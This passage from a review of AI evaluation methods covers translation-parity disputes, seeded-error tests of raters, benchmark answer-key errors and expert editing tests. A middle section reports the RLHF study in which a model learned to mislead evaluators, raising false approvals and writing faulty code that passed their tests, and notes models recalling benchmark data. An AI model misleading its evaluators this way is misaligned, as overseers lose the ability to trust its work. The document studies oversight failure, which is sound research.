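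The English–Maasai results show that a ranking can mean little when all the scores are low. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 9.8 points out of 100, and the human reference came second with 9.6. Different raters' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.17. Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable, but a score below 10 for professional work may mean that the evaluation failed too.

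The third explanation is that raters no longer notice the errors that matter. In the Serbian recheck, the researcher found that the official raters had left some invented words unmarked and marked some correct passages as wrong. The researcher also marked especially idiomatic passages, which ordinary error marking doesn't reward. These made up about 4.2 percent of the human translation and 3.5 percent of Gemini's, but 5.7 percent of a middle-ranked system's, so counting them would not simply restore the human lead.

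Professionals agree least about the errors that now separate the best systems. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent rounds of expert marking from WMT's 2023 campaign, using an F1 score that is 1 if two raters mark the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. The score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones, and only 0.10 for deciding which passages contained no error. As systems improve, they make fewer major errors, so their ranking depends more on the minor ones. Careful raters also overlook errors. In the Google re-annotation study, a second look added many marks.

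The errors that remain may also be too rare in ordinary test texts to affect the scores. The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), deliberately collects them. Its 307 contributors submitted 3,456 examples, in 109 languages, that most leading systems translate badly. For each example, they supplied a correct translation and one or more rules describing what a system must get right. Another contributor reviewed each accepted example.

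One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", which a system has to translate into Czech. The nurses must be men because they share a men's record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used "sestry", a word for female nurses. The sentence comes with a rule to look for this mistake, so people who would have overlooked it can catch it, and so can AI judges that would have made it themselves.

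The benchmark shows that machines still make clear errors on short, ordinary-looking sentences. It cannot measure how often they do so in normal use, because contributors chose examples that machines get wrong. It also does not compare machines fairly with people, because the contributors who wrote the correct translations knew where the difficulty was. A fairer test would give the same sentences to translators who had not seen the rules.

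Another way to help raters notice errors is to show them several translations at once, because an error in one may stand out next to a correct version. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators on ten English–Japanese translations from the 2025 contest. When raters saw three translations on screen instead of one, the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17, and they spent less time on each passage.

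The human translation also moved up. When raters saw one translation at a time, it ranked fifth of ten, 4.9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked third when they saw three or four at once, trailing by 1.9 points with three and 1.4 with four. Seeing translations side by side may have exposed machine errors that raters had missed, although the study also found that a translation scores slightly lower when a stronger one is beside it.

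In the official 2025 results for English–Japanese, the human reference came first, 3.4 points ahead of Gemini. The later study used other raters and a smaller set of texts that excluded fiction, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, professionals ranked human work from the same contest anywhere from first to fifth, and these rankings are too unstable to support a claim of parity or of human superiority for this language pair.

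The evidence supports each of the three explanations in some cases. Expert error marking once showed machine translation to be weaker but now often favours it, so machines have probably matched or passed ordinary agency translation in several widely used languages. In some language pairs, poor human reference translations exaggerate the machines' lead. Errors that raters miss make the ranking of the top few systems unreliable, but they can hide a human advantage only if raters miss more of the machine's errors than of the human's. Readers with extra time and sources could check both versions to find out whether this happens.

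WMT (2026) planned to use side-by-side rating in its 2026 contest, to encourage translators to start from machine output when writing references, and to have no human reference for many language pairs. Without an independent human translation, the contest can rank machines but can no longer test parity with humans. In the pooled ratings from Microsoft's 2018 study, the crowd scored a corrected machine translation significantly lower than one that people had made from scratch.

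## Tests with errors whose location is known

The indicators described so far compare verdicts with each other, so they cannot reveal a fault that everyone involved has missed. A more direct test is to give evaluators outputs whose faults the tester already knows, without telling them which outputs those are, and count how many faults they catch. The tester repeats this for each new model. If the detection rate falls, evaluators are becoming less able to find such faults, even if their agreement and approval rates are as high as before.

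### Seeded errors and hidden answers

One design uses seeded errors, which the tester plants in otherwise sound outputs. Unlike an attention check, a seeded error should be about as hard to find as a real one. The tester chooses the type, severity and frequency of the errors, and can show other raters the unaltered version to measure false alarms. Seeding can also test raters on tasks that nobody on the team could grade unaided, because changing a correct constant in a long derivation is much easier than finding an incorrect one. But if the original already contained an error, the test will count a rater's correct objection to it as a false alarm.

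The other design uses the model's own errors. The tester gives the model questions with known answers and hides the correct answers from the raters, as in the entrance-exam experiment described earlier. This works only for tasks that have an answer key, such as exam questions or programming problems with a set of tests. The key usually shows that an answer is wrong but not where the reasoning failed, so a rater who rejects the answer for a bad reason can still get credit. Easy questions belong in the set too, because models can't be assumed to be reliable on them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that making language models larger and fine-tuning them had not produced a range of easy tasks on which people could depend on them.

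### How many items a test needs

Suppose evaluators catch a share $p_1$ of the faults in the old model's outputs and $p_2$ in the new model's. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

seeded items in each period. The constant 7.85 comes from the choice of 80 and 5 percent. A fall from 80 to 60 percent requires about 80 items per period, and a fall from 80 to 75 percent requires about 1,100. A team that plants 80 errors per model will therefore usually overlook a loss of five points. If the loss recurs with each of four models, comparing the latest result with the first one has a good chance of revealing it, while comparing each result with the previous one does not.

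The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. If ten raters judge the same eight seeded faults, the tester has 80 verdicts but only eight faults, and one obvious fault adds ten catches. The usual correction multiplies the required number of verdicts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of verdicts per fault and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same fault. With ten verdicts per fault and a correlation of 0.2, a requirement of 80 verdicts rises to about 220, which takes 22 faults.

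### How often to plant an error

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, which is hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Real targets turn up in well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

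These studies are mostly about visual search, and reading a report for unspecified faults is a different task. If the effect carries over, a test in which half the outputs contain a planted error will overstate the share of errors that raters catch in ordinary work. The detection rate could also fall just because the model has improved and faults have become rare, even if each fault is as visible as before. A tester can check for this by giving some raters a batch with more seeded errors. If their detection rate recovers, rarity was at least part of the problem.

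Planting errors at realistic rates requires raters to review many outputs. If 1 percent of outputs contain planted errors, raters must review 8,000 to see 80 of them, compared with 800 at a rate of 10 percent. Planting errors also does not necessarily keep raters alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials (extra cases with a known target) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

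### Which errors to plant

The detection rate also depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 crowd workers each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. The researchers had left some explanations untouched and planted one kind of error in each of the others. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

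| Explanation | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% |

Raters would detect 58 percent of the errors in a test with equal numbers of the three kinds, and 39 percent in a test with only omissions. If the tester changes the mix between models, the detection rate can rise or fall even if the raters do not change. The tester should therefore keep the mix fixed and report a separate rate for each kind of error. Omissions deserve particular attention because they were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models.

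Confident phrasing also lowered the odds that a worker reported an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral phrasing. The questions were moral ones, on which people can reasonably differ, and workers who disagreed with the model's conclusion were somewhat more likely to report an error in its reasoning. Some apparent detections may therefore have been objections to the conclusion.

### A model trained on approval

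*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the best-known test that uses a model's natural errors. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF on two tasks and hid the correct answers from the evaluators.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. The participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for any other.

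In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code. Pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct judgment to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. For both tasks, the researchers had first hired more people and dropped those whose work in a training phase was poor, careless or dishonest.

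For reading, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of answers to reading questions, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

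| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. A developer who saw only the approval rates would have concluded that the model had improved.

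With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong verdicts on reading answers rose to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. Greater leniency alone does not explain the rise, because about half of the answers were right, so approving more of everything would have added as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

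The researchers calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the rise. They had about 100 such questions per setup. By the formula above, detecting the change takes about 63 questions for reading with the task-specific reward and about 107 for programming, so the programming result is closer to the limit of what a sample this size can detect. The programming result also comes from only ten evaluators, though nine of them made more mistakes after RLHF.

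RLHF training can lead a model to write faulty programs that pass evaluators' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was completely confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

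### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found two serious problems in the reading task. First, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after 482. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the questions. Second, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument but not the story, so the model was trained to score well on answers that the reward model could not check.

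When they ran the original code with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

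In a further run, Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the missing text cannot fully explain the original pattern. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless attribute that pattern entirely to the two problems with the stories.

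Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so it is unknown how often evaluators would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. They also retrained the model only with the general reward, although the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent came from the task-specific reward, which also had no access to the story. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test whether this changed the result.

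These objections don't invalidate the study's measurement of the evaluators. The cut stories affected how the model learned, but the evaluators had the whole passage, and the answer key came from readers with no time limit. The study shows that evaluators can make many more errors while the model's correctness stays the same, and that checking their judgments against a hidden answer key can detect this when approval doesn't.

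Researchers still dispute whether ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in normal practice. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though the original paper had not mentioned it. When the original researchers rewarded the model for actual correctness as a check, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less. Both sides' results suggest that the danger comes from rewards that don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the disagreement is largely about how often real reward models have this flaw.

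### Experts who check an AI's judgments

Developers increasingly use AI judges and ask people to check them, and the same kind of test applies to these people. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

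The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors, if an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10 percent of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. They caught a larger share of undeserved praise (51 percent) than of undeserved criticism (40 percent).

The experts revised their own scores in only 21 percent of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad judgment without changing their ratings. But an expert who has already scored a video and then rejects the AI's score has no reason to change anything. Few revisions could therefore mean that the experts checked well or that they didn't check at all, so the agreement ratings are the better measure.

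Like the artificial marks in Google's translation study, these errors tested only whether experts would reject a wrong judgment. The researchers had also discarded planted errors that the experts could not have identified from the video alone. The test therefore measures attention more than knowledge. By contrast, a video on meiosis contained a natural error, placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, while the AI judge caught the mistake.

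Two medical studies found high false approval rates among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. These figures may not carry over to practice, because a product that a hospital would use would probably be wrong far less often.

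PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. A summary by Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately correct the errors, a false approval rate of 65 to 75 percent. With only four faulty drafts, the result could depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

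### Planted bugs in code review

OpenAI ran an early large test of this kind on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

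ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticize code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The procedure put the models at a disadvantage, because the contractors who inserted the bugs had to check that an AI critic sometimes missed them. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to the brevity of their reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular code libraries, for example) and the difficulty of some bugs.

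The models in this study are long out of date, but the results for the human reviewers are still useful because these were the people whose judgments trained ChatGPT. At the study's 50 minutes per review, 80 seeded programs take about 67 hours to review, and 1,100 take more than 900.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A seeded test measures only how well evaluators find the errors that someone thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with bugs that raters had previously found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find. But the natural bugs were also an unrepresentative sample, because raters had already caught all of them.

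To find errors that raters had missed, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless." When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its criticism, and in 24 percent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without AI criticism, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer similarly poorly only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and a persuasive criticism can be wrong. Still, they suggest that ordinary outputs contain serious errors that a second reader will usually also miss.

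The same team also tested contractors on naturally occurring errors. Contractors saw two AI solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests, without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. AI criticism did not significantly help them, although it had made contractors' reviews of ordinary code more thorough.

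Automatic detectors can fail in a similar way. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Such a probe had been almost perfect on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model wrote.

It is hard to write planted errors that test evaluators well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. All 11 systems missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. The study did not test people, but Park and colleagues' crowd workers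 were also weak at detecting omissions. A tester who only adds false statements will therefore probably overestimate how much evaluators catch.

One possible correction is to use the seeded detection rates to estimate how many natural errors of each kind there are. If reviewers find $F_k$ natural errors of kind $k$ and catch a share $d_k$ of the seeded ones, the estimated total is

$$N_k = \frac{F_k}{d_k}.$$

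If reviewers catch 40 percent of seeded omissions and 70 percent of seeded contradictions, for example, and they find 40 natural omissions and 70 natural contradictions, there were probably about 100 of each. Litvak suggests a version of this method but points out that it fails for errors that nobody catches. The method also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as seeded ones of the same kind, which is in doubt.

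The most serious risk is that the seeded errors go out of date. In the earlier example of a model with hidden faults, a tester who kept planting the old kinds of error would still measure a detection rate of 80 percent after the true rate had fallen to 19 percent.

The tester can reduce this risk by keeping some seeded errors the same for every model and adding new ones based on the latest model's known mistakes. The tester needs to calculate detection rates separately for the two groups, because the new errors may be harder to catch. Where an answer key exists, the tester can also compare how often raters catch seeded errors and the model's own errors on the same kind of task. If raters catch 80 percent of the seeded errors but only 50 percent of the model's own, the seeded errors are too easy, and the lower figure better indicates how much the raters miss.

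## Disputes that the model wins on re-examination

Testing evaluators against an answer key works only if the key is right. As models approach the ability of the people who wrote the key, more of the answers that graders mark wrong turn out to be correct. A developer can track this by collecting the questions on which the model and the key disagree, having adjudicators decide which answer is right, and reporting the share decided in the model's favor. The adjudicators should not know which answer came from the key. A high share means that the people who wrote the key, and probably anyone of similar skill, can no longer mark the model's work reliably.

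### Why the key's errors take over

Suppose that the answer key to a 1,000-question benchmark is wrong on 5 percent of the questions, that a model's errors are independent of the key's, and that the two give different answers when both are wrong. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, it matches the key on 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1 percent of questions. Graders mark the other 69 answers wrong, but the model is right on 49 of them. The key is right on 19, and neither is right on one.

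| Model's true accuracy | Score against the key | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually right | Share won by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 430 | 30 | 7% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 45 | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 49 | 71% |

The key is the same in every row. The share rises because the model makes fewer errors of its own.

A related result holds even if the errors are not independent. The model and the key can differ in accuracy only through questions on which exactly one of them is right. If the model wins $W_M$ disputes and the key wins $W_K$ out of $N$ questions, then

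$$\text{model accuracy} - \text{key accuracy} = \frac{W_M - W_K}{N}.$$

In the last row this is (49 − 19)/1,000, or three percentage points, the difference between 98 and 95. If the adjudicators are right, adjudicating the disputes can therefore show whether the model has become more accurate than the key, but not how accurate either one is, because the two may share errors.

### Disputed physics answers

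*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to fail several of them. The researchers consulted the specialists and learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the specialist's corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

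Chandra and colleagues do not say how many answers they overturned or describe the adjudication as blind. Persuasion by the model is still unlikely to explain the reversals. The answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess, and the specialists were re-examining their own work, so any bias probably favoured the answer key.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks. One benchmark was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The benchmarks' automatic graders rejected 250 answers, and physics PhD students looked for the cause of each rejection.

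| Benchmark | Answers rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Many of the grader errors were trivial. One program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

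The model was confirmed right in only 95 of the rejections (38 percent), those caused by grader error. Another 4.8 percent were model errors. The rest do not establish that the model was right, because reviewers chose "faulty question or key" whenever either was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong, and neither side wins a dispute over an ambiguous question.

Two reviewers judged 196 of the cases and chose the same category for 71 percent of them. Most of their disagreements were about what was wrong with the benchmark. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14 percent.

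The corrected scores are weaker evidence. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions. But they had looked for faults only in questions the model had failed. Removing any 86 failed questions from the original 202 would have raised the score to about 82 percent, whether or not they were faulty.

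### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used human experts and its own AI tools to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7 percent of the text-only questions. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

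FutureHouse blamed the incentive used to build the exam. The organizers had screened out questions that leading models answered correctly, which raises the share of remaining questions whose answer in the key is wrong. In the example above, a model that is right 80 percent of the time fails to match the key on 240 questions, and the key is wrong on 50 of those. If a benchmark kept only those 240 questions, its key would be wrong on 21 percent of them instead of 5 percent.

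*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the organizers' own estimates of expert disagreement with the answers, which are 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough. Much of the difference between 18 and 29 percent may therefore come from the standard of proof. A contradictory article doesn't always show that an answer is wrong, and an expert who doesn't object may have missed an error.

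In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

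Zhai and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the answer key. A team that cannot adjudicate every dispute could therefore start with those in which the model is most confident, but it should not report the model's win rate on those disputes as the rate for all disputes.

### Coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real problems in open-source Python projects. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and then selecting 500.

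OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other working solutions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

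Like the physics audit, this one counted faulty problems rather than correct solutions. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, were faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best reported score had just risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the benchmark would soon have stopped showing further progress.

A score above the ceiling set by label errors is also a warning. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a set of labelled telephone recordings, estimates that 97.1 percent of its labels are correct and notes that a score much higher than that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". OpenAI found a similar warning sign in a coding benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from a later release of the software that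 were not in the problem description. Models from three companies could also reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The company has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but the audit also found that some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed, which had made models look better. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent.

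Strict and lenient marking have opposite effects on the score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for imperfect human markers that applies equally to tests. If a model is truly right with probability $\theta$, and markers accept a share $s$ of right answers and a share $u$ of wrong ones, its expected score is

$$r = s\theta + u(1-\theta).$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $u = 0.15$, a model that is right 50 percent of the time scores 55 percent, and one that is right 98 percent of the time scores 93.4 percent. The tests score the weak model too high and the strong one too low, so progress looks slower than it is.

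### Errors that the model and the key share

An audit of only the disputed questions will miss faulty questions on which the model and the answer key agree, and these can be common. Ansari and colleagues checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, regardless of how the model had answered, and found 30 of them faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had originally scored 61 percent, the equivalent of 30.5 questions. Even if it got full marks on the 20 sound questions, it must have received credit on at least 35 percent of its attempts at the faulty ones. Some of the faults were missing assumptions, and the model may have guessed what the question's author intended.

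*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of machine-made labels for online shopping, estimates how many errors remain after adjudication. Disputed labels made up 11.1 percent of the total, and 66.8 percent of them were wrong. After a single expert corrected these, the estimated error rate of the whole set fell from 9.5 to 2.1 percent. This estimate assumes that the expert was always right, so all of the remaining errors are in labels that nobody disputed.

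In an older study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts reviewed 934 photographs from the ImageNet collection whose labels an algorithm had flagged as doubtful, and found 386 errors. They also found 160 errors among 1,000 photographs it had not flagged. At those rates, the unflagged photographs contain most of the errors unless the algorithm flags more than about 28 percent of the collection. In over half of the 160 unflagged cases, though, more than one label applied to the photograph.

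An audit should therefore include a random sample of the questions where the model and the answer key agree. If adjudicators check 300 of them and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the agreed answers contain an error they could recognize.

### Adjudicators who read the model's argument

An adjudicator who reads a persuasive but wrong argument may award the dispute to the model. The model in the first table that is right 90 percent of the time is less accurate than the key. It should win 45 of its 145 disputes and the key should win 95, with neither right in the other five. If adjudicators are persuaded to side with the model in 38 of the 95 cases that the key should win, the count becomes 83 to 57, and the model seems more accurate than the key. This reversal happens once adjudicators accept more than about 26 percent of the model's wrong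 answers in these disputes, which is lower than every false approval rate in the RLHF experiment described earlier.

The audits guarded against this to different degrees. In the review of 250 rejected physics answers, the PhD students saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI review. Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models as evidence when they checked the exam. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro were better protected, because they judged each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis.

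Adjudicators can also solve the problem themselves first. For CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their reviewers worked out their own and then compared them with the model's. On 56 questions in their original wording, 82.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts matched the reviewers' answers. Its published score on the full set of 70 was 32.3 percent. The other 14 questions can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66 percent even if it had failed every attempt at them. However, the reviewers were allowed to use AI tools, so their answers may not have been fully independent of the model's.

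Blind review is easiest when the answer is short, because the team can remove the reasoning, write both answers in the same notation, put them in random order and let the adjudicator choose either, both or neither. The reasoning can't be removed from a proof, which has to be judged with its argument. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a procedure for checking an automatic grader, in which a qualified person labels 600 responses without seeing which model wrote them or what the grader decided. The researchers fix the sample and the grader's settings before they see any human label.

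A convincing but wrong argument can still persuade adjudicators who don't know who wrote it. To measure how often this happens, a team can add disputes to the audit in which the model makes such an argument. It can then report the adjudicators' false approval rate on these disputes next to the share of real disputes that the model wins.

### Whether experts can still improve the output

Many outputs, such as medical advice, can't be checked against a short answer in a key. For these, a related sign is whether experts can still improve what the model wrote. In an editing test, experts revise the model's outputs, and the original and edited versions are then scored blind, either by other people or against fixed criteria. The test measures the average gain from editing. If the gain falls to zero, either little is left to improve or the experts can no longer see what to improve.

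The best-known example comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations and grading criteria that OpenAI prepared with 262 physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while physicians who worked without AI scored lowest. Editing no longer gave physicians this advantage with the April 2025 models, and unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

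o3 scored 0.60 out of 1, so the newer answers could still have been much better by the benchmark's criteria, but the physicians did not improve them. They may not have known which additions would earn points, and OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. GPT-4.1 was also both the grader and one of the models being graded, although it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

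On OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the company's workspace for clinicians, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians wrote their own answers instead of repeating the editing test, so the result does not show whether they could have improved the model's answers.

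Editing can also fail to help because raters don't value the edits. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) tested revisions of replies to people seeking advice about their well-being. Raters preferred GPT-4o's replies, revised by an AI with expert guidance, about as often as chance, and human replies revised the same way did worst. The study suggests that expert edits may add restrictions and hedges that raters don't see as improvements, even though some of those hedges may make the advice safer.

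The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text improved. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors made substantially fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human ones, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed. Those with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily. Heavy editing may not help either. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that extensive changes to AI-written computer science abstracts were often ineffective, though it had few expert editors.

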